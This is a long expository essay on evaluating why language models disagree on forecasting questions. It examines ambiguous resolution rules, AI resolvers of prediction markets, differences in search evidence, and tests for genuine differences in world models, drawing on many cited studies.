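The event a question asks about may have no sharp boundary. In 2025, a question on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. It drew over $200 million in trades. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. They disagreed about what counts as a suit rather than about what he wore, and the question resolved no.

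A question's date limits can cause confusion when a relevant event falls just outside them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on Kalshi, another betting site, about whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April 2026. He had signed a widely reported one on 18 April. On 22 April the market price still implied a 66% chance. Gemini 3's forecast was 31%, on the grounds that traders were probably counting the earlier order. The president signed no executive orders that week.

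Some rules name no source. Gu and colleagues excluded one Kalshi question from their trading experiment for this reason. It asked whether a particular Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but didn't specify a ranking. The best-known leaderboards can disagree, so the result depended on which one the operator chose. Later versions of the question name the LM Arena leaderboard.

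Judges can also reach different answers when a question names the type of data but not the source. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) warn their AI forecasters about a case in which the data site Trading Economics put Ukrainian debt at 1.84 billion hryvnias and the International Monetary Fund put it at 7 billion. Both sources are reputable, but they define the debt differently.

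Edge cases are outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, such as a tie, a postponement or a revised figure. If a government shutdown closes the statistics office, there is no figure to settle the unemployment question. One resolver might annul the question (withdraw it because there is no fair way to settle it), and another might wait for a late release.

### Forecasting the event or the resolver

A forecast can depend more on how the source measures something than on what happens. Another Kalshi question in Gu and colleagues' experiment asked whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock, would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. It had held 415.44 million for weeks, but on 11 March the government announced an emergency release of 172 million barrels. Gemini 3 initially put the chance of yes at about 13%. It reversed its bet on 30 March because the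 official report gives the level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays, and the government had awarded the first contracts only on Friday 27 March. The next report still showed 415.44 million. A second model could have made the same predictions about how much oil would leave and when, but still have answered 13% because it overlooked the cutoff.

Models can also differ because one forecasts the event and the other forecasts the resolver. The probability that a question resolves yes is

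P(resolves yes) = P(event) × P(resolves yes | event) + P(no event) × P(resolves yes | no event)

Suppose that models C and D both give a 60% chance that a ministry will publish an obscure tender by the end of the year. Both also predict that the resolver will rely on a web search, which would find the tender 70% of the time if it exists and wrongly report one 2% of the time if it doesn't. C answers the question as written and gives 60%. D forecasts the resolver's verdict and gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 43%. Their answers differ by 17 points even though they agree about both the tender and the resolver.

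Bosse and colleagues give a real example of such a resolver. One of their questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Their AI resolvers got it wrong because they found no search results about such additions and took that as evidence that there had been none.

If C and D are right about the resolver, C's expected squared error on this question is 0.03 higher than D's, which is twice the difference between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) across all of Bosse and colleagues' questions. An evaluator can detect this kind of disagreement by asking each model for both the probability of the event and the probability that the question will resolve yes. If the models agree on the first probability but not the second, they disagree about the resolver.

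### How often resolvers differ on carefully checked questions

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to automate the whole process. In autumn 2025 they had AI agents with web access draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, all to be settled by the end of the year. Other agents then checked each draft. To test for ambiguity, they checked whether the question defined its terms, gave a time zone, and distinguished "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", and whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. To test resolvability, an agent had to open the source, if the question named one, and find the current value. Only questions with top marks for quality, clarity and resolvability passed, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

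In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents settled each question under instructions to interpret the criteria extremely literally. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. They were not unanimous on 131 questions (8.7%). The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and the third disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102.

The same model with the same prompt disagreed with itself on 4.7% of questions, and changing the prompt raised that to about 6.7%. If the third agent is about as consistent as the other two, roughly 70% of its disagreements with them would have occurred without any change of prompt. The questions had passed a strict ambiguity check, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the search for evidence.

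Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 disputed cases. It sided with the Gemini majority in 74% of the cases that had one, and annulled five questions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rule allowed the source. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any road safety grants on a certain page between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini settled it from the current page, which showed an update date within that period. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or looked up archived copies from those months.

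An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four errors: one wrong yes, one wrong no and two missed annulments. Three of the 100 questions needed annulling, one because a government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the required figure. None needed annulling because of unclear wording, which suggests that the ambiguity check worked better than the source check, though three cases are very few.

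From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1 to 8.4%). Metaculus, a forecasting site with questions written by people, has historically annulled about 8%. The interval includes 8%, so the comparison doesn't rule out equal rates, though they conclude that their questions are clearer than Metaculus's. Their questions also ran for three months at most, while some on Metaculus run for years, which gives a source more time to disappear.

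The system annulled only 0.3% of questions. If the sample is typical, about 45 of the 1,499 should have been annulled, and the system resolved most of those as yes or no instead. Opus saw only the disputed questions, so the system could not annul a question on which the Gemini agents all agreed.

Different models can agree on a wrong verdict. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models from different companies settle 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. Agreement is still useful evidence. The best way of combining the three verdicts was right on 83% of all questions. The models were unanimous and most confident on 47% of the questions, and accuracy on those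 was 98%. Resolvers should work separately. When the models read each other's reasoning before giving a final verdict, accuracy fell to 76%, because confident models that were wrong persuaded others that had been right.

### What disputed markets show about wording

On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless someone else challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Wen and colleagues collected 558 disputed markets and tested whether language models could have predicted the disputes. They mixed 549 of them with 549 undisputed markets and gave four models only the rules and the dates. The best model classified 57% correctly and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

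The models did much better as judges. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 of the disputed markets by web search, using only information from before the vote. Three matched the official verdict 88 to 90% of the time, and the other two 71% and 78%. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, who may have been wrong. The cutoff date was only an instruction in the prompt, so some searches may have turned up later reports of the verdict.

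Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of a rule isn't decisive in whether people dispute it, and that disputes come mainly from outside developments such as conflicting reports. A much larger study suggests that wording does matter. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined 529,408 Polymarket markets. Traders had disputed 1,634 of them (0.31%). A statistical model trained on information available when a market opened separated disputed from undisputed markets with an AUROC of 0.78. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those settled from an automatic data feed.

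The two results are compatible. Mahrous and Di Pietro could train their model on far more cases and use the topic and the type of source as well as the wording. But almost all the markets it ranked as risky were never disputed, because disputes are rare. A platform can use the model's scores to choose which groups of markets to review, but not to predict which market will be disputed.

Disputes also measure unclear rules imperfectly, because people have more reason to challenge a verdict when they have money at stake. The disputed 0.31% of markets had 8.6% of the trading volume, and an unclear rule in a $500 market may go unchallenged. The low dispute rate also reflects the mix of questions, since many recent markets are only about the price of a cryptocurrency over the next 15 minutes.

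Wen and colleagues found that Qwen Max gave the same verdict on all three runs for 96% of the disputed markets. Checking the rules with a panel of three copies of Qwen would therefore have revealed almost no ambiguity, even though people had disputed these questions.

### When the judge is a reference answer

Many tests have no resolver. Instead, a program compares each response with a reference answer. If the reference is only one of several acceptable answers, models can get very different scores for equally good work.

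Ghaleb (2026), in *Doc2CI*, investigated how often this happens. He asked 16 models to write settings for services that automatically build and test software, using 3,363 task descriptions from the services' documentation. The score was the similarity between a model's output and the example in the documentation. For 852 descriptions, the best model scored at least 0.72 and the worst at most 0.35. Ghaleb drew a random sample of 86 of these, compared the best output with the two worst, and recorded the main cause of each gap:

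| Main cause of the gap | Cases |
|---|---|
| The outputs differed in completeness, usually a fragment against a whole file | 51 |
| A low-scoring output was broken, for example prose instead of settings | 18 |
| The reference wasn't a settings file of the kind requested | 15 |
| Both outputs were valid but took different forms | 1 |
| The description allowed several correct answers | 1 |

In one case the reference was the single line "permissions: {}". GPT-4o wrote exactly that line and scored close to 1, while two CodeLlama models put the same setting inside a complete, valid file and scored close to 0.

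Ghaleb concludes that 68 of the 86 gaps (79%) don't reflect a difference in the models' ability to write the settings. That seems right for the 15 cases with an unsuitable reference. The 51 differences in completeness are less clear. The prompt asked for a "minimal" configuration with nothing unneeded, so a model that wrote a whole file arguably ignored an instruction. But the prompt also asked for a valid configuration, and a fragment often isn't valid by itself. Two careful judges could disagree about which output was better, and Ghaleb reports no independent second judgment of these 86 cases.

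The 79% applies only to extreme gaps. Ghaleb drew a separate sample of 385 outputs without regard to the size of the gap. In that sample, 77% of the problems were model errors and 15% came from the description or the reference. The two samples count different things, but one would expect this contrast if a search for large gaps also collects flawed items.

### Testing the rule before anyone forecasts

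An evaluator can find out whether careful judges would agree by having them apply the rule to outcomes that haven't happened. The resolvers are blind, meaning that they see neither the models' forecasts nor each other's verdicts:

1. The evaluator writes several imagined outcomes, including a clear yes, a clear no and some awkward cases.
2. Each resolver applies the rule to every outcome and answers yes, no or annul, with a reason.
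3. If the resolvers differ, the evaluator rewrites the rule and tests it on new resolvers, or drops the item.
4. Only then do the models forecast.

For the unemployment question, ten resolvers might give these verdicts:

| Imagined outcome in the adjusted series | Yes | No | Annul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rates of 5.6, 5.7 and 5.8% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly rates of 4.5, 4.4 and 4.5% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
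| Monthly rates of 4.8, 4.9 and 5.2% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Monthly rates of 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1% | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| A quarterly average of 5.1%, later revised to 4.9% | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| No figures because of a government shutdown | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The evaluator learns from the resolvers' reasons that some of them looked for any month above 5%, some rounded the average of 5.03% down to 5.0%, and some waited for revisions. The new rule uses the unrounded average of the three monthly rates as first published, and annuls the question if any of them is still missing on a certain date. Suppose A's forecast then moves from 48% to 47%, and B's from 33% to 32%. The gap is still 15 points, so these edge cases didn't cause it.

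The order of the steps matters because an evaluator who has already seen the forecasts could, even without meaning to, choose the version of the rule that preserves an interesting disagreement. A resolver who has seen the forecasts also knows which model each verdict would favour.

Research on rules for AI systems already includes parts of this test. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a pool of language models as a panel of reasonable judges and uses entropy to measure how much their verdicts differ. In the table, the first two rows have an entropy of 0 bits and the third has 0.97. The paper also proposes telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance by its text or by its purpose. This lowers disagreement on average without changing the rule, but not every instruction works consistently. RuleForge, a method from *Aligning Judge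 Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), has one model rewrite a set of rules while another searches for scenarios that are still ambiguous. The judge's verdicts on 500 new scenarios were more consistent under the revised rules. Part of the improvement may come from stating which rule takes priority. A forecasting question can similarly state which source prevails if two conflict.

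One reader's certainty doesn't show that other readers would agree, a distinction that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) traces to earlier work. Asking one model whether the rule is clear, as Bosse and colleagues did, may be simpler than collecting ten verdicts, but it is less safe. Asking one model to predict the ten verdicts is also less safe, because the models in Wen and colleagues' study were poor at predicting disputes.

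The panel needs to be fairly large. Suppose a fifth of careful readers would apply the rule to some outcome differently from the rest. The chance that n independent resolvers all give the same verdict, and so miss the disagreement, is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ, or 52% for three resolvers, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Copies of one model aren't independent, as the Qwen result shows, so the panel should include models from several companies and preferably some people.

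The test also has two gaps. First, it can only expose problems in outcomes that someone thought to write down, so it will always miss some disputes if Wen and colleagues are right that most come from unexpected developments. Second, it checks the rule but not the source. For a recurring figure, the evaluator can check the source by having the resolvers settle last quarter's version of the question from the actual website. This would reveal a source that doesn't publish the required number, which was the flaw behind two of the three annulments in Bosse and colleagues' sample.

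### What clear questions leave out

Questions that everyone would settle in the same way can be less interesting. Bosse and colleagues advised their question-writing agents to replace vague events with specific indicators. For example, a question could ask whether either China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether they will go to war. The missile question would be much easier to settle. But it would resolve no if there were a naval blockade and no missiles, and two models that agree about the missiles may disagree considerably about the risk of war.

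Outside experts rated 149 of the questions that passed the checks. They judged 12 to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and 25 to be trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues noticed that many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. The answer was almost always no, so capable models will rarely disagree on these questions.

Dropping contested items also changes the mix of subjects. Kota's three resolvers were divided on 24% of the politics questions and 13% of the sports questions. An evaluator who dropped all of these would have fewer politics questions relative to sports, although the models' beliefs may differ most on politics.

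It's therefore usually better to rewrite a contested item than to drop it. One option is to add several precise questions to the broad one, about missiles, a blockade and a declaration of war, and compare the models' answers across the set. Another is to write the judgment into the broad question's resolution rule, for instance by resolving it yes if at least seven of ten named historians call the conflict a war. The question then makes explicit to both models that they are forecasting a panel's opinion, and who is on the panel.

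## Do the models differ in belief or only in the information they had?

Suppose the question and the resolution rule are both clear, and model A puts the chance of unemployment above 5% at 47% while model B puts it at 32%. The question gives both models the current rate, 4.7%. A also has a search tool and has found last week's redundancy notices, in which employers announce layoffs. B has no search tool, and its training data end a year before those notices. If B would also forecast 47% after reading them, the models differ in their information about this economy but not in their beliefs about how it works.

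### How one model comes to know more

Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Gemini's training data may cover a February event that Claude's do not.

Stated training cutoffs are only a rough guide. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It denied having information about later events, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had already discussed a visit. They recommend treating a model's release date as the safe limit. They also note that one model may have had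 access to more human forecasts of an event than another.

Search tools can create much larger differences, especially when evaluators test models on questions that have already resolved. Tao and colleagues searched for information on 60 such questions, using the search services' own filters to exclude pages published after the forecast date. For 92% of the questions, one service's results still practically revealed the outcome. If A searches with a filter like that and B works from memory, A may find the outcome that B has to forecast.

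Some useful data never appear in search results. One of Tao and colleagues' questions asked whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, but the probability on the betting market was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The evidence was probably in sales-tracking data that search engines don't index. The resolver can also fail to find data like this. A model may also find the right page and not use it. According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with search tools often answer from the snippets in the results without opening the page.

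Whether such a gap is a real difference depends on what the evaluator is testing. Suppose the question is how many people a ministry employs, and only A has read the ministry's report. A test of knowledge should count A's better answer as a real difference. If the evaluator is comparing judgement, the gap is an artifact, because B might have drawn the same conclusion from the same report.

Tao and colleagues also measured how much the choice of search service matters. Every two days, they saved what four services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets, and they later gave the saved results to the models. Four in five pages appeared in only one service's results. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average squared error ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the service, while four models that read the same service's results ranged from 0.217 to 0.244. Tao and colleagues conclude that the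 evidence can matter as much as the model. But one outlier accounts for most of each range. Without the worst service, Gemini's range shrinks to 0.212–0.218, and without the worst model, the range across models shrinks to 0.217–0.220.

Scores can be similar even when the evidence differs greatly. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), an agent correctly answered 25, 25 and 26 of 100 hard questions using three search services, but its first search found supporting evidence for 24%, 12% and 9% of the questions, respectively.

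### Exchanging the evidence

To separate evidence from judgement, the evaluator can have each model forecast from its own research and from the other's. Each model first writes down the facts it would use, without a forecast. Fresh runs of both models, with no search tool, then forecast from each set of notes:

| | A's notes | B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| A forecasts | 47 | 43 |
| B forecasts | 38 | 32 |

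The original gap of 15 points runs from the top left to the bottom right, where both the model and the notes change. In each column only the model changes, so the gaps there measure judgement. In each row only the notes change:

judgement = [(47 − 38) + (43 − 32)] / 2 = 10

evidence = [(47 − 43) + (38 − 32)] / 2 = 5

The two effects always add up to the original gap, but they can have opposite signs. If A's judgement made it 10 points more pessimistic than B but its evidence made it 10 points more optimistic, the models would give the same forecast, and only the exchange would reveal the disagreement.

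With ten runs in each cell and a standard deviation of 5 points, both effects have a standard error of about 1.6, so the evidence effect is probably real. The difference between the notes' effect on B (6 points) and on A (4 points) could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is 3.2.

Repeating the forecasts doesn't show how much the research varies. Another search by A might have missed the notices. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after two days, 71% of the pages were new, partly because the news had changed. To learn how A's research usually differs from B's, an evaluator needs several sets of notes from each.

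Bosse and colleagues filled in part of such a table. They separated research from forecasting, which let them test several models on the same research. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better:

| Forecaster | GPT-5's research | Gemini 2.5 Pro's research |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 0.179 |

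Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 can't come from better research, because both used GPT-5's. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could come from research, judgement or both, and the two empty cells for those models would show which. (*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) crosses two models in three roles for a similar purpose, to test whether a model is better at predicting what its own forecasts depend on than what another model's do.)

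### Different models with identical evidence

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that gives every model the same evidence. For each event, GPT-4o searches the web and summarizes about ten sources. Each model receives these summaries and current prices from Kalshi, then gives a probability for each possible outcome.

Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, for example, the sources reported that Madrid's Kylian Mbappé was ill and that Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning, with 20% for a draw and 10% for Al Hilal, and cited Madrid's line-up problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, 13% and 8%, and put more weight on Al Hilal's missing scorer.

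To compare two models, Yang and colleagues used the L2 distance between their forecasts, which for probabilities pⱼ and qⱼ is

√Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

For the football match, the distance is √(0.09² + 0.07² + 0.02²) = 0.12. Averaged across events, the distances between pairs of models were generally large. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models from the same family, were 0.43 apart on average, the second-largest distance of any pair. GPT-5 gave fairly similar forecasts at three levels of reasoning effort.

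A distance of 0.43 can come from a few large gaps between forecasts or from many small ones, so it doesn't mean that the forecasts were 43 percentage points apart. Two outcomes with gaps of 30 points each give a distance of 0.42, and so do 50 outcomes with gaps of 6 points each. The benchmark's events have 53 possible outcomes on average, so a large distance may consist of many small gaps.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models "reason about events in fundamentally different ways". But they don't report how far apart two runs of the same model were, so some of the 0.43 distance may be due to chance. They queried models ten times in another experiment, but only to turn repeated yes-or-no answers into a probability. Random variation would also push the three GPT-5 versions apart, so their similar forecasts suggest that GPT-5 is fairly consistent between runs, but they are little evidence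 about the Llama models. Scout also rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market was almost certain. That general tendency adds to the distance without any disagreement about a particular event.

Models given the same evidence in the prompt can still have different information, because each also draws on its training. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events from before October 2023. GPT-5 was right about every event in economics and politics that it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember events in every category, but almost everything they claimed to remember about politics and weather was false. To check whether a model already knows the answer from training, the evaluator can ask the question without any evidence and see whether one model does suspiciously well.

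Models given identical evidence sometimes differ because one makes a simple mistake. Before an American football game between the Eagles and the Titans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 result for news of the coming game. Tao and colleagues' other three models read the same pages correctly, and Claude's error was gone two days later. A different kind of failure occurred on a question about whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still gave a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market's was 6%.

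Copies of one model can also disagree just because they have different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini the same half of the documents on each question and divided the other half among them. Before the copies exchanged views, any difference between their forecasts could come only from the documents or from chance. Li and colleagues argue that copies of a model given identical documents make nearly identical forecasts and gain little from discussion.

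### Repeat runs and neutral articles

Something other than A's notes may cause B's forecast to change after B reads them. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used two controls that would suit an exchange of evidence. They used 500 questions about news events to test three forecasting systems built on small open models.

The first control was a repeat run with a new random seed. In one of the systems, this moved forecasts up or down by an average of 6 percentage points, and 12% of them crossed the 50% line. Each forecast was already the median of five samples, so a single sample would probably have varied more. Without further runs, a 6-point change in one of that system's forecasts, like B's in the table, could be random variation.

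The other control was a placebo. Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on the topic to each question to measure the effect of extra text alone. These articles raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points, depending on the system. Random changes would mostly cancel out over 500 questions, so adding articles probably caused this shift.

In the unemployment example, the evaluator could give B neutral notes about the labour market that are the same length as A's and contain no new figures. If these raised B's forecast from 32% to 34%, only 4 of the 6 points would come from the content of A's notes.

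### Who gathers the shared evidence?

A set of notes may favour the model that wrote it. A will tend to record the facts its own reasoning uses and leave out those B's reasoning would have used. Its notes may also contain conclusions, such as "layoffs on this scale usually raise the rate within months". If B accepts that sentence, it has adopted A's judgement, but the table will show the change as an effect of evidence.

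The results so far don't suggest that this advantage is always large. Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5 on GPT-5's own research, and GPT-4o ranked in the lower half of Prophet Arena although it had gathered the evidence for all the models. Neither result rules out a smaller advantage. The evaluator can reduce the risk of one by removing conclusions from the notes, sharing the original pages instead of summaries, or having a third model do the research.

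Evidence selected by a third model isn't neutral either. When Tao and colleagues gave all four models results from a different search service, their ranking changed, though most of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. It's therefore safer to compare A and B on at least two independently gathered sets of evidence.

A harder problem is that choosing what to look for is part of judgement. If A searched for redundancy notices because it believes that layoffs announced now raise unemployment next quarter, its search reflected a belief about the economy that B may not share. Giving B the notices removes that difference before anyone has measured it. Bosse and colleagues describe research and judgement as partly interchangeable, since a forecaster can look up how often earthquakes occur or estimate it by intuition.

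Two results suggest that the choice of searches matters. Tao and colleagues examined the cases in which the models did much worse than the market. They attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models hadn't received as to misreading. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or the model that planned the searches had never looked for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash made these diagnoses with access to the outcomes, which can make a missing fact look more obvious than it was. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro's average squared error on 500 questions fell from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received research and forecasts on three to five sub-questions. The improvement may come from choosing good sub-questions or just from doing more research.

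The evaluator can test whether B lacked access to the notices or would not have looked for them by giving it the same search tool as A, with saved results so that both search the same pages. If B finds the notices and its forecast rises to 38%, it had only lacked access. If it searches for something else and stays at 32%, the models differ in what information they look for, and someone comparing world models would want to record that difference.

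### The order of the tests

For the unemployment question, sharing the evidence reduces the gap from 15 points to an average of 10. The gap is 9 points with A's notes and 11 with B's.

The 5 points also depend on the evaluator having named the series before sharing the evidence. At first, with no series named, A forecast 78% and B 33%. If the evaluator had shared A's notes at that stage, and the notes quoted the unadjusted rate, B might have switched to that series and forecast 70%, cutting the gap from 45 points to 8. Naming the adjusted series afterwards would have left the gap at 9. The evidence would then seem to explain 37 points and the reading of the question none, whereas in the original order the reading explained 30 and the evidence 5. An evaluator who reports the size of each step should therefore also report the order, or try several orders and average the results.

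## How can the remaining difference be shown to be one of world models?

After the evaluator has named the series, fixed the resolution rule and given both models the same evidence, A and B still differ on the unemployment question. Averaged over both sets of notes, A forecasts 45% and B forecasts 35%. The earlier tests have ruled out many causes of this gap, but they don't show that the models represent the labour market differently. A may just give forecasts close to 50% on every subject. If A's forecasts are always a third as far from 50% as B's, A will forecast 45% whenever B forecasts 35%.

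A hedging model passes the earlier tests because it hedges on every run and in every wording, and its answers to a question and the reverse question still add up to 100%. Subtracting the constant offset between the models doesn't remove the effect of hedging, because hedging raises low forecasts and lowers high ones.

The evaluator therefore needs positive evidence of a difference in world models. Four results would provide some:

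- The difference fits the models' answers to related questions.
- It predicts which model will give the higher answer on new questions that someone else has written.
- It narrows when the evaluator fixes a crux, a sub-question on which the models differ and whose answer could change their forecasts.
- Outcomes favour one side.

### Related questions

The quickest check is to change the threshold. In the table, B's best guess for the unemployment rate is about 4.8%. The last three columns show different versions of A, all of which give 45% on the original question:

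| Will the rate exceed... | B | A hedges on everything | A is less certain about unemployment | A expects higher unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%? | 100 | 67 | 93 | 100 |
| 4.5%? | 80 | 60 | 61 | 86 |
| 5%? | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5.5%? | 5 | 35 | 30 | 9 |

If A expects higher unemployment, its forecasts should never be below B's. The other two versions of A are hard to tell apart near the current rate of 4.7%, but the 3% question separates them. A model that is unsure about the labour market can still be fairly sure that unemployment won't fall that far, whereas a model that hedges on everything can't go above 67%. If A answers 99, 85, 45 and 10, its forecasts fit the last column well.

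The evaluator can then test a more specific explanation. For example, A's forecasts may assume that higher interest rates affect employers within months, while B's assume it takes a year. If so, A should also forecast fewer job vacancies than B for next quarter, and their forecasts of unemployment in 18 months should be closer together.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a pattern like this among human forecasters. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, most of whom were "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). But both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. For a broader set of severe harms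 over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. These answers are consistent with the groups disagreeing largely about speed, although the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes than extinction or collapse.

Language models often give inconsistent answers to related questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. They looked for answers that would let someone bet against the model and win whatever happened. For example, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, its answers imply that $1.10 is a fair price for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1. When each question had its own chat, the models contradicted themselves in this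 way more than half of the time for almost every type of contradiction. When the related questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 in one of the 30.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no representation that carries over from one chat to the next. Chance is another possible cause, because even answers that add up to 101% allow such bets. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster reduced the size of its contradictions by 42 to 53%, depending on the type. So run-to-run variation probably accounts for much of the inconsistency, but not all of it.

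To test whether a model has a stable picture of the labour market, an evaluator should ask each related question in a separate chat and average several runs. In a shared chat, the model can adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones. This may be why most models did very well on Yang and colleagues' consistency check in Prophet Arena, where a model forecasts all the outcomes of an event together.

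Logical consistency is also a weak test, since two models can each be consistent and hold opposite views. It doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the GPT-5.1 study, a language model without special training removed every contradiction from the forecasts but made them 4% less accurate. A model trained for the task improved accuracy by 9% when it also read the reasoning behind the related forecasts, and by 3% without it.

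### New questions from someone else

An evaluator with enough existing answers can nearly always find an explanation that fits them. A better test is to write down the explanation and its predictions first, then collect answers to new questions. Someone who hasn't seen the models' earlier answers should write these questions, so that the choice of questions can't favour the explanation.

The most useful new questions are those on which the possible explanations make different predictions:

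| New question | B | If A expects a faster effect of interest rates | If A hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will job vacancies fall next quarter? | 70 | A above 70 | A below 70 |
| Will construction employment rise next quarter? | 30 | A below 30 | A above 30 |
| Will the statistics office change its survey method this year? | 10 | A near 10 | A above 10 |

The second question also guards against the constant offset. If A's answers were just a few points higher than B's on every question, A would be above 30% on this one too.

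Suppose the interest-rate story predicts the direction of the gap on 20 new questions. If the directions were random, the chance of getting at least 15 right would be about 2%, and the chance of getting at least 14 right would be 5.8%. This calculation treats the questions as independent, so 20 questions about layoffs in the same industry would be much weaker evidence than 20 varied ones.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a similar design to compare whole models. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved when it stored two responses together instead of separately, which indicates how many patterns the responses share. They adjusted this for how often each character appeared. They used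 ten unrelated benchmarks to measure how much more often than chance the two models chose the same wrong answer.

On all ten benchmarks, models whose responses had less in common also shared fewer errors, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and the interval excluded zero on only four of the individual benchmarks. The design is still worth copying, because a coincidence in the open-ended responses would be unlikely to recur on ten separate tests. However, the study predicts how often two models will fail together, while an evaluator of split items needs to predict which model will give the higher answer.

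### Fixing a crux

The third test tries to locate the disagreement. In an invented example, the question is whether a parliament will pass its budget on time, and C is the event that a small coalition party backs it. Both models give the budget a 90% chance if C holds and a 30% chance if it doesn't. But A thinks C is 80% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely, so their forecasts are

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

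B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The evaluator asks both models to suppose that the party backs the budget, and both give 90%. Asked to suppose that it doesn't, both give 30%. The whole 36-point gap therefore comes from different beliefs about what the party will do.

Another pair of models could arrive at the same two forecasts while agreeing that C is 50% likely:

| | If C holds | If C doesn't hold | Overall forecast |
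|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 96 | 60 | 78 |
| Second model | 54 | 30 | 42 |

Fixing C leaves gaps of 42 and 30 points. The party's decision strongly affects both forecasts, but it isn't what these models disagree about.

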